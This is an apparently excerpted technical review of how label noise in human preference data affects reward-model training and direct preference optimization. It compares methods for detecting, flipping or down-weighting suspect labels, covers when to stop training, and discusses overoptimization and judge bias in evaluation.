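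Unlike random labels, these labels teach the model a real fault, so the test belongs in a separate run with the same settings, after which the developer discards the model. Testing several patterns, such as a closing sentence, padding, and agreement with the user's opinion, would be better than testing one. As in Burns and colleagues' experiments, the timing for one bias is a poor guide to the timing for another that is harder to detect.

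## Are the preference pairs fitted late the mislabeled ones?

Planted pairs measure how much a reward model has memorized, but they don't identify which of the annotators' labels it has memorized. To identify them, several methods assume that the annotator probably made a mistake if a pair's loss is still high after the model has trained on it. If this assumption were reliable, a developer could correct or leave out the suspect pairs and keep training, or stop as soon as the loss on them began to fall. Results with randomly flipped labels give the assumption some support. It is less safe for real annotators' labels, because a correct but unusual label can also keep a high loss.

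### Preference strength and label flipping

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs and defined a pair's preference strength as its average margin across the models. A negative strength on a training pair means that the models, on average, failed to fit its label. In one pair with a strength near zero, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses ask what kind. In a pair with a strength of 9.2, the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplies it. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 54.4% of held-out pairs with a strength near zero, slightly above chance.

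The team sorted the training pairs into tenths by strength and trained a new model with 7 billion parameters on each tenth.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Weakest two tenths | Below 50% |
| Next two tenths | About 50% |
| Other six tenths | Clearly above 50%, though the strongest tenth was not the best |

When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on the weakest 20% of preference pairs, models trained on those pairs became much more accurate. The team takes this as confirmation that the original labels were wrong.

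But flipping would help in this test even if those labels were right. The ranking picks out pairs whose labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the dataset. A model trained only on these pairs learns the reverse pattern, so it scores below chance on ordinary held-out pairs, and flipping the labels restores the original pattern. GPT-4's disagreement with most of the weakest labels is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 hadn't been trained on them as a reward model.

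The earlier length example shows how flipping labels can go wrong. In 20 of 100 pairs, the worse response is longer, and annotators choose it in 14 of those 20. They also mislabel 8 of the other 80 pairs. Suppose the reward model has learned to choose the longer response in the 20 pairs and the better response in the other 80.

| | Wrong labels, 20 tempting pairs | Wrong labels, other 80 pairs | Total |
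|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| After flipping every label the model contradicts | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Flipping corrects 8 labels but makes 6 correct ones wrong, so the number of wrong labels falls by only 2. Those 6 were the labels that opposed the length bias, and with them reversed, the new labels give a model no training signal against that bias.

Wang and colleagues also compared an ordinary reward model with models trained on data in which suspect labels were flipped or softened. They tested the models on three held-out sets: the original human labels, GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and the pairs on which the two agreed. The ordinary model did best on the human labels, peaking at around 4,500 steps, just before the end of the first epoch. On the other two sets, its accuracy fluctuated a lot, while the models trained on flipped or softened labels were stable and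 did better overall.

Uniform random label flips would not change the ranking of the models, apart from sampling error. The conflicting results suggest that the ordinary model had learned predictable labeling mistakes, or that GPT-4's judgments differ from the annotators'. In either case, a developer using the original held-out labels would have chosen the ordinary model.

### Two models that select each other's data

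Zhang, Jing and colleagues tracked each HH-RLHF pair through training and recorded its average loss, how much that loss varied between epochs, and its accuracy, meaning how often the model ranked the pair as labeled. Most pairs were what the team calls robust, with a low and steady loss. Non-robust pairs had a high loss and low accuracy. Ambiguous pairs had a widely varying loss and an accuracy close to chance. Training the reward model on the more robust half of the data led to a better language model than training it on all the data.

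The team infers from the loss that both non-robust and ambiguous pairs are noisy, but has no clean labels to check this against. In one non-robust pair, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence. The chosen response gives advice and the rejected one refuses. That label looks wrong to someone judging harmlessness, but an annotator judging helpfulness could have chosen it deliberately, and HH-RLHF contains both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

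Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), trains two reward models side by side:

1. At the start of each epoch, sort the pairs so that those with the largest reward margins come first.
2. In each batch, let each model select the pairs with the largest margins in favor of the recorded choice. The share it selects is one minus the estimated flip rate.
3. Train each model on the pairs that the other one selected.

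With an estimated flip rate of 20%, each model trains on 80% of every batch. Having each model filter the other's data should keep either one from reinforcing its own mistakes, and a version in which a single model filtered its own data did worse. But two models trained on the same labels can share a length bias, and both will then filter out the pairs that contradict it.

The team tested CRM on a language model with 3 billion parameters, flipping HH-RLHF training labels at random.

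| Labels flipped | Ordinary training, held-out HH-RLHF pairs | CRM, same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.05% | 72.39% |
| 20% | 66.47% | 70.43% |
| 40% | 59.99% | 61.12% |

CRM was better at every noise level, though by only about one point at the highest. On RewardBench, CRM raised the reported overall accuracy by 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were flipped.

| RewardBench category, 40% flipped | Ordinary training | CRM |
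|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.43% | 85.20% |
| Chat Hard | 44.08% | 34.92% |
| Safety | 71.19% | 68.87% |
| Reasoning | 72.49% | 86.15% |
| Overall, as reported | 64.42% | 74.36% |

The simple average of the four categories rose by only 1.5 points, from 67.3% to 68.8%. The reported overall scores probably weight every prompt equally, so categories with more prompts, such as reasoning, count for more. Almost all the improvement was in reasoning. Accuracy fell by nine points on Chat Hard, which contains trick questions and subtle differences between responses. This drop would be expected if the filter removed difficult but correct pairs along with the flipped ones, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

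Even when the team randomly flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered preference dataset, an ordinary reward model's losses on flipped and unflipped pairs overlapped heavily. CRM increased the gap between the two groups' losses.

### Counterfactual memorization

A high loss identifies labels that the model hasn't fitted. To find out which labels it has memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues compared models that had trained on a pair with models that had not. The difference is the pair's counterfactual memorization:

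CM = P(correct | pair in training) − P(correct | pair held out)

Here "correct" means agreeing with the recorded label. Suppose models give the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.6 without it. The CM is then 0.3, and the other 0.6 comes from what the models learned elsewhere. Averaged over every pair, CM is the gap between training and held-out performance, and the values for individual pairs show which ones contribute most to that gap.

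The team created 25 training subsets, each leaving out some users, and trained a reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. All of a user's pairs stayed together, so a model could not learn a person's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out one. The team started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and trained only added weights, about 2% of the total, to save compute. Other studies have found that training this way reduces memorization, so training all the weights might produce more memorization.

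They used two datasets in which people judged responses to their own prompts. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 pairs. Its users rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The English part of the Community Alignment dataset has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs. One language model wrote all of its responses, and users picked the best of four.

To see which pairs the models memorized, the team trained a small network to predict CM from features of the pair, then estimated how much each group of features contributed to the prediction. The network explained 39% of the variation in CM on PRISM and about a third on Community. The table shows the average size of each group's contribution.

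| Feature group | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.45 | One model wrote everything |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behavior | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Characteristics of the user | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The reward models ranked PRISM's 21 language models much as users did, apparently based on writing style, since their inputs didn't identify which model had written each response. When a response from a usually weaker model won, they often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. They also had to memorize many of the pairs in which people preferred a refusal or a short answer. These labels contradict a shortcut the reward models learned, but they aren't necessarily wrong.

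The models also memorized pairs with a strong user preference, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that memorization mostly means fitting wrong labels. The more strongly a user preferred one response, the better the models did on that pair after training on it. When the pair was held out, preference strength made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues describe these pairs as easy and argue that a reward model should memorize the difficult ones instead. But the held-out results suggest that the pairs were easier for the users than for the reward models.

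The training method probably explains part of this in PRISM, because its loss included the user's margin. Such a term normally requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences. The Community models were trained without it and gave a similar result, but the team had to estimate preference strength for them by comparing users who saw the same responses, and users began from a shared prompt only about 2% of the time.

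A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results. All of these findings are associations, and the estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair has only five held-out measurements.

### How both findings can be true

High loss and memorization occur at different stages of fitting a label. The preference pairs below are invented, and each is shown with the probability a model gives to the recorded choice.

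| Pair | Held out | In training | CM | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label, not yet fitted | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Flipped label, memorized | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Short answer the user really preferred, memorized | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Strong preference, memorized | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Obvious preference | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The pair with the highest loss has hardly been memorized. If training continues, it may come to resemble the pair in the second row, with a low loss and a high CM. The studies that use high loss to find errors look at labels the model has not fitted, while Verhoeven and colleagues measured what their models had memorized after three epochs, two more than validation accuracy justified.

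Neither measure can identify a wrong label by itself. The second and third pairs in the table have the same numbers throughout, although one label is an accident and the other records what the user wanted.

Experiments with random flips avoid most of this ambiguity. A random flip usually contradicts the pattern in the other labels, so it tends to have a high loss. Real mistakes are often plausible, and a model may fit them early, as Merdjanovska and colleagues' model did. If annotators consistently overrate long responses, the mistaken labels that result will have a low loss, while correct labels that favor shorter responses will have a high one.

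Even with random flips, most of the labels a reward model contradicts can be correct. In the earlier example of a model with 74% clean accuracy and 20 flipped labels in every 100, the model contradicted 15 wrong labels and 21 correct ones. Flipping all 36 would raise the number of wrong labels from 20 to 26, because every label would then match the model's prediction. Flipping labels can help only if the developer limits it to pairs where the model is much more reliable than the annotators. Wang and colleagues' pairs with very negative margins may meet that condition.

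### Reading memorization from the loss

A falling training loss doesn't show which labels the model is fitting. Suppose 20 out of 100 labels are flipped, and the model gives each clean label a probability of 0.8 and each flipped label 0.2. The average loss is 0.50. If the model then memorizes the 80 correct pairs, raising their probability to 0.95 while the flipped labels stay at 0.2, the loss falls to 0.36. That is well below the level that signals memorization at this flip rate, even though the model hasn't fitted any more wrong labels.

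Stopping at that point might still be sensible, because the features a model uses to memorize a correctly labeled pair can interfere with its predictions on other responses. But the fall in loss would not justify the usual explanation that the model has finished learning the preference and started fitting the annotators' mistakes.

A developer could instead watch only the pairs with the highest loss after, say, half an epoch, and stop when the model begins to fit them. This would work if those pairs were mostly labeling mistakes. But if they were mostly pairs where a short answer or a refusal was right, their loss would fall because the model was learning when its shortcuts fail, and the rule would stop training just as the model began to learn this. Developers can avoid this problem by planting pairs with random labels and watching those.

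### SelectiveRM: leaving out suspect examples

A developer who distrusts some labels doesn't have to stop the whole run. SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, leaves part of the data out of each update and continues training on the rest. It works on single responses with a rating, not on preference pairs. For each batch it does the following:

1. Turn each prompt and response into a vector, zᵢ, using a frozen language model. Similar texts should get similar vectors.
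2. Compute the reward model's current prediction, r̂ⱼ, for every example.
3. Calculate the cost of matching example i's recorded rating, rᵢ, with the prediction for example j.
4. Find the cheapest way to match a share κ of the batch, and leave the rest unmatched.
5. Update the reward model to reduce the prediction error on the matches.

The cost in the third step is

Cᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

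where ℓ is the prediction error. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the prediction is close to the rating. This is a form of optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, including the wrong labels.

Suppose a batch contains ten nearly identical responses, nine rated 1 and one rated 0, and the model predicts 0.9 for all of them. The squared error is about 0.01 for each response rated 1 and 0.81 for the one rated 0. If κ is 0.9, the method leaves out the 0 rating. The best κ in the experiments was roughly one minus the noise rate, so a developer still needs an estimate of that rate.

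SelectiveRM also relies on the early-learning phase, because it has to exclude wrong labels before the network fits them. An example can match its own prediction at a distance of zero, so once the network has memorized a wrong label, the match incurs almost no penalty and the label passes the filter.

Pan and colleagues prove that the clean error on the selected examples is at most the matching cost plus a term for the noise that remains among them. The proof assumes that similar texts have similar true scores, and it does not bound the error on the examples left out. A further assumption is that the selection contains much less noise, which holds if wrong labels conflict with the labels of similar texts. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when the noise resembles a systematic pattern, as it does with a bias toward long answers.

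The team converted ratings from three datasets into two classes and flipped some of the training labels. All the methods trained a three-layer network on frozen features from an existing reward model. The table shows mean squared error on test labels without added noise, where lower is better. Co-teaching is an older method in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other, much as in CRM.

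| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Label Wave | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.067 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM did best, but Label Wave, which chooses a checkpoint and keeps all the data, achieved roughly 70 to 77% of that improvement. Co-teaching helped much less. These results support choosing a checkpoint by prediction changes, but they come from a small network trained on frozen features for up to 600 epochs, which is very different from a language model trained on preference pairs for one epoch.

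It is also unclear why SelectiveRM works. A version without the text-similarity term scored 0.065 on HelpSteer, almost as well as the full method. As described, the cost function ties a rating to its own text only through that term, so removing it should have worsened the score much more.

Language models trained against the rewards also improved. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, rose from 0.727 with the ordinary reward model to 0.745 with SelectiveRM. Its scores on two other safety tests rose from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. Another language model judged the responses.

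### Minority preferences that look like errors

If people honestly disagree, the minority's labels have a high loss even when the reward model is perfect. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A and the rest prefer B. A model that predicts this split correctly has a loss of 0.36 on each majority label and 1.20 on each minority label. It can't reduce both unless its input includes who made the judgment.

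Each way of handling suspect labels has a different effect on this group:

| Treatment | Labels for A | Labels for B | Probability of A that training aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 70 | 30 | 0.7 |
| Drop the 30 labels with the highest loss | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip those 30 labels | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Stopping early can leave the model's probability of preferring A near 0.7, which preserves the disagreement as a small reward margin. Dropping or flipping the dissenting labels removes the disagreement from the data, and further training then makes the model increasingly certain of A.

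The PRISM results suggest that this would affect real disputes. Pairs about controversial political topics tended to have middling accuracy whether or not the models had trained on them, and Verhoeven and colleagues connect this to users who take different sides. The models also did worse on pairs with a non-English response when those pairs were held out, but not when the models had trained on them. A filter that ran early in training could discard these pairs before the model learned from them.

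In Community, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users joined in a second round of recruitment, which supplied about 13% of the total and aimed to recruit more people with less education. The team found no difference in their English proficiency or choice of topics, and treats the effect as an artifact of how the data was collected. The effect could also reflect different preferences. Either way, a loss-based filter would probably remove a larger share of these users' labels, though none of the filtering studies checked for this.

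A developer can check this by comparing the share of labels removed from each group of annotators. The developer can also ask the original annotators to judge some of the suspect pairs again. In the small study of repeated comparisons, people made the same choice 68% of the time, as expected if each choice matched their usual view with probability 0.8. With that probability, annotators who rejudged 200 suspect pairs would repeat about 40 choices if their first labels all went against their usual views, and about 160 if the labels all matched those views. Rejudging can't detect a stable bias, because someone who overrates long answers would probably choose the long answer again.

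## Stopping direct preference optimization

Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is a weaker guide to when to stop direct preference optimization (DPO) than to when to stop training a reward model. A reward model only has to score responses, so this accuracy measures most of what a developer needs from it. DPO trains the language model that will generate the responses, and that model can get better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones while the responses it generates get worse.

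### The loss and the implicit reward margin

DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the average reward while keeping the model close to a reference model. The reference is normally a copy of the model at the start of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved from it, and a coefficient β sets the penalty for moving. The best model for this goal, π*, has a known form:

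π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y a response and r the reward. Solving for r gives β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −log σ(m), with m = β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

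where π is the model in training. The quantity m is the implicit reward margin. It takes the place of the reward margin and requires only the probabilities that two language models assign to existing text.

The table shows two invented outcomes of training on one pair, with β = 0.1.

| Model | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −60 | −50 | 0 | 0.69 |
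| Trained model A | −58 | −56 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Trained model B | −64 | −62 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

Both trained models count as correct on this pair, yet both are still about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. Model B has also become less likely to write either response. That probability has moved to other responses, and the pair doesn't show whether those are any good.

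### How margins change during training

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived an equation for how each margin changes. It covers a simple case in which every response is a single token, such as yes or no, and only the model's last layer changes. For DPO, the margin of pair j changes at the rate

dmⱼ/dt = (β²/τN) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) · sᵢⱼ · kᵢⱼ

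The sum runs over all N training pairs, and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor 1 − pᵢ is the residual of pair i, kᵢⱼ is the similarity between the prompt features of pairs i and j, and sᵢⱼ is 2 if the two pairs have the same recorded choice and −2 if they have opposite choices.

Training on one pair therefore changes the margins of all similar pairs, so a correct majority at first lowers the margins of flipped pairs, as in the early-learning phase. But training on a flipped pair also raises its own margin, and its features match themselves better than any other pair's features do, so the model can later memorize it.

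### What the theory guarantees

Im and Li consider both uniform label flips at a rate ε and labeling mistakes that fall mostly on close calls, like the mistakes that Gao, Alon and Metzler simulated.

They assume that the prompts' features form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, one for each correct answer. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its center. If the centers are far enough apart, the share of unseen pairs that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

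c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of features and c a constant. With 512 features, the exponential factor is 0.47 for γ = 1/8, which guarantees little, and practically zero for γ = 1.

The guarantee also requires the flip rate to stay below a limit that depends on the number of training pairs. A lemma in the proof gives this limit as 1/2 − (3(2 + γ)/2γ)·√(ln N/N), which works out as follows:

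| Training pairs | Highest flip rate, γ = 1 | Highest flip rate, γ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.6% | None |
| 10,000 | 36.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 | 45.2% | 35.5% |

Random flips do so little damage here because the first updates follow the difference between the average features of the two labeled groups. Uniform flips multiply that difference by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Im and Li expect the result to hold when flip rates vary between examples, with ε as the average. That seems too optimistic if the flip rate depends on the features, because the flips can then change the direction too.

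The theorem applies only early in training, up to time t = τ sin(δ)/β² for DPO, where δ is small. The margin equation implies that no margin can have grown much beyond sin(δ) by then. If δ is 0.1, the model gives no recorded choice a probability above about 0.53, and the average loss, which starts at 0.69, is still at least 0.64. The theorem therefore shows that an accurate early checkpoint exists, but not how long the accuracy lasts or when to stop.

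### The Llama-3.1-8B experiments

Im and Li tested the theory by fine-tuning all the weights of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They used two Anthropic datasets, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate). They flipped from 0% to 50% of the labels, in steps of five percentage points, and repeated each setting ten times.

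The distance between the average features of the two answers was 5.1 on the safety dataset and 18.3 on the trading dataset. As the theory predicts, accuracy held up under more label flips when the distance was larger. An instruction-tuned version of the model had larger distances on both datasets and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model had smaller distances and was less robust.

A developer can measure this distance before training, but a measurement based on the recorded labels will be too low. If 20% of the labels are randomly flipped, the measured distance is about 60% of the real one.

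These experiments don't test early stopping, because every run lasted two epochs and the team compared flip rates rather than checkpoints. The responses were also at most six tokens long, so ranking two answers is nearly the same task as producing one. With answers of several hundred words, most of what the model might write doesn't appear in any preference pair.

### Two early results that seem to conflict

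Optimizing a language model too much against a reward model can make it worse, a problem known as overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed this by using a large reward model in place of human judges to label data for a smaller one. Optimizing too hard against the smaller model's score lowered the score the large model gave. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open whether a slight decline in one of its experiments was also overoptimization.

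Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also happens with DPO. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. At low β, which lets a model move far from the reference model, most 6.9-billion-parameter models wrote their best summaries within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, their win rate fell while their KL divergence from the reference model kept rising.

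Performance also declined with two related methods. One of them, IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a fixed target for the margin, was less prone to this decline. Small models were more prone to it. Penalizing length changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline.

A developer could not have told when to stop training from the loss or from accuracy on preference pairs. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between this accuracy and win rate.

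People usually cite Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, for the opposite result, that a model can fit its training pairs almost perfectly without losing benchmark scores. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) compared epoch counts on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. The final model, trained with DPO for three epochs, scored 7.34 out of 10, the highest among the models of its size that the paper compared.

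| | Rafailov and colleagues | Tunstall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries of Reddit posts | General chat |
| Who labeled the pairs | People | GPT-4 |
| Who judged the output | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Measure | Win rate against the dataset's summaries | MT-Bench score, and win rate against an older model |
| Value of β | Seven values | 0.1 |
| Training length | One epoch | Three epochs |

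The results are compatible. The early peaks occurred with low β, and a benchmark of 160 chat questions may not show a decline that appears in direct comparisons of summaries. In addition, GPT-4 both supplied Zephyr's preference labels and graded its answers, so a model that had learned GPT-4's mistakes would get credit for them. Zephyr's scores are good evidence that three epochs didn't ruin the model by GPT-4's standards, but they do little to rule out learned systematic errors.

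### Later evidence on label noise

Rafailov and colleagues did not vary the share of wrong labels, so their experiments can't show how much of the decline came from annotator noise. Fu and Xue (2026) did vary it in *TPMM-DPO*, using iterative DPO. After each round of training, the model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and the updated model becomes the next reference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for three rounds of one epoch each and flipped some of the labels in each round. The table gives the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

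| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |

The model was still improving in the third round without added label flips, but it was best after the second when 10% or 30% of labels were flipped. The declines that followed, of about two points, are small for a test on 1,000 prompts, but at 10% flips the win rate on prompts from another dataset also dropped, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Label noise evidently moves the best stopping point earlier in iterative DPO. This may not carry over to a single long run, where the preference pairs and the reference model stay fixed.

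Fu and Xue's method merges the weights of earlier checkpoints into the next reference model, instead of using only the latest checkpoint. With this method, the win rate was still rising in the third round when 10% or 30% of the labels were flipped, but not when 50% were.

### PLC-DPO: correct, flipped or tied

Another approach is to correct the labels during training, using the implicit reward margin as evidence. In *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), training begins with ordinary DPO and then treats each pair as a mixture of three cases:

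| Case | Loss | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| The label is correct | −log σ(m) | Raises it |
| The label is flipped | −log σ(−m) | Lowers it |
| The responses are tied | log(1 + e^\|m\|) | Moves it toward zero |

To set the mixture weights, the method subtracts a running average from the pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation. The result, z, is positive if the margin is above average. In the simplest version, the weights for correct, flipped and tied labels are proportional to e^z, e^(−z) and e^(−|z|). A pair with z = −2 then gets a weight of 0.96 for flipped and 0.02 for each of the others. At z = 0 the three weights are equal, and the method uses the ordinary DPO loss because the margin isn't clear evidence for any of the three.

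Because z is relative to the average, the method can reverse a label that the model agrees with. If margins average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.2 has z = −1.6, and the simple version gives the reversed label a weight of 0.92. The weights also overstate the noise. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, the average weight on the reversed label was 0.27, though some of the other labels were presumably wrong already.

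PLC-DPO wrote better responses than ordinary DPO in most tests. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, and the next best method reached 55.5%. On two fairly clean datasets it matched DPO, with win rates of 50.0% and 50.9%. After the team flipped 30% of the labels in those datasets, it won about 70% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same labels. Most of the benefit came from reversing labels. In tests on a small model, the average win rate was 59.0% for the full method, 57.6% without the case for tied responses and 51.6% without the case for flipped labels.

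### Tests for self-confirmation

Using a model's predictions to check its own training labels might reinforce its mistakes. In the earlier length example, flipping every label that conflicted with the model's predictions left no training signal against its bias.

Cho and colleagues ran several checks for this. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight their method gave to a label being flipped was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. Because there were four times as many unflipped pairs, they still received about 62% of the total weight. When the team lengthened the initial period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training, the method identified flipped pairs about as well as before, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%, so early corrections don't seem to lock in the model's initial preferences.

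On clean data, the weight for "flipped" also predicted which labels a separate reward model would reject. But that reward model and the judge behind most of the win rates both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so any bias they share would raise both results. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on 200 prompts from one benchmark, PLC-DPO won 56.75% of its comparisons with DPO, and the closest competitor won 56.5% of its own.

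None of these checks would reveal a bias that the model learns during ordinary DPO, before the corrections begin. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

### Weighting pairs without clean labels

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give suspect pairs less weight instead of reversing them. Earlier methods of this kind learned the weights from a small set of clean labels, called metadata. Qu and colleagues replace the clean labels with a consistency test. Each update works as follows:

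1. A small network assigns each training pair a weight, based on the pair's margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards.
2. The language model takes a trial step on the weighted DPO loss.
3. The method translates the prompts of a second batch into Chinese and back into English. It then measures how well the trial model's confident preferences survive the rewording.
4. The small network adjusts its weights to improve this consistency, and the language model takes its real step with the new weights.

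A theorem explains why weights can help. Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer response A if nobody made mistakes. The correct margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. With 20% random flips, only 74% of the recorded labels favor A, and DPO's target margin falls to 1.05. Giving each label for A 3.2 times the weight of a label for B restores the correct margin. But the theorem assumes that the weights are set using clean labels, so it doesn't cover the consistency test. Like Shi and colleagues' filter, that test can't detect a consistent length bias.

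The team trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch with randomly flipped labels, then used GPT-5.1 to compare the trained model's responses to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO. The table's score is one plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means equal wins and losses.

| Task | Labels flipped | Weight, unflipped pairs | Weight, flipped pairs | Score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
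| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 1.48 |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| Dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

In the last row, the network hardly distinguished flipped pairs from the rest, yet the model still beat DPO. A fixed formula that sets the weight to σ(m) did nearly as well there, scoring 1.20. Some of the advantage must therefore come from something other than finding wrong labels. The weights may help by limiting how far the model moves from the reference, which stopping earlier would also do.

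The method did about as well as a version guided by clean labels, and sometimes better. Its results depend on the confidence threshold a preference must meet to enter the consistency test. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the win rate was 54.6% at a threshold of 0.55, 61.6% at 0.60 and 50.9% at 0.70. A developer without clean labels would need a judge to find the best threshold.

### Whether correction removes the need to stop

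Correction seems to delay the decline without preventing it. Cho and colleagues evaluated checkpoints throughout training on HH-RLHF, and every method eventually got worse, though PLC-DPO lasted longest. About 45% of the way through training, its win rate on prompts like those in the dataset was still 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the other methods.

The team blames the old responses in the dataset, which are worse than what the starting model could already write. Correcting labels can't fix that, because even the better response in a pair may be worse than the model's own. PLC-DPO was the only method whose best checkpoint earned a higher reward than the starting model, so by this measure it was best not to train with the other methods at all.

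Both studies otherwise compare corrected training with ordinary DPO after a full epoch. If ordinary DPO peaks a quarter of the way through the epoch, saving that checkpoint might achieve part of the reported gain without corrected training. A fairer comparison would use one judge to select each method's best checkpoint and another to compare the selected checkpoints.

### What to log and what to judge

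Some of the useful signals come almost free with the DPO loss, while others require the model to write responses during training.

| Signal | Needs generated text | Needs a judge | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, margins and accuracy on held-out pairs | No | No | The quality of what the model writes |
| Log-probability of chosen responses, relative to the reference | No | No | Whether moving further helps or hurts |
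| KL divergence and length of new responses | Yes | No | Whether moving further helps or hurts |
| Win rate against the starting model | Yes | Yes | Mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators |

The log-probability of chosen responses can help a developer decide when to stop. If the reference model was fine-tuned on those same responses, the average drop in their log-probability roughly equals a KL divergence between the reference and the trained model. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose as this divergence grew, then fell past a certain point. That point depends on the model and the loss, so a developer can't copy it from a published curve. But they could find it by measuring win rates with a judge during one run, then use the logged log-probability as a warning in later runs with the same setup.

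Judging a few checkpoints is practical. If two checkpoints each answer the same 500 prompts and the judge prefers the later one 55% of the time, that is 2.2 standard errors from an even split. Sampling checkpoints every tenth of an epoch would be sensible with a low β, since the peak may come within the first quarter.

The judge should not be the model that labeled the training pairs, as it was for Zephyr, where GPT-4 did both. A different judge can still share the annotators' preference for long answers. To check for this, a developer can pick 100 prompts on which the later checkpoint wrote the longer response and ask careful readers which checkpoint's response is better, without showing them the judge's choices. If the judge picks the longer response 80 times and the readers pick it 50 times, the later checkpoint's higher win rate probably comes from the length of its responses.
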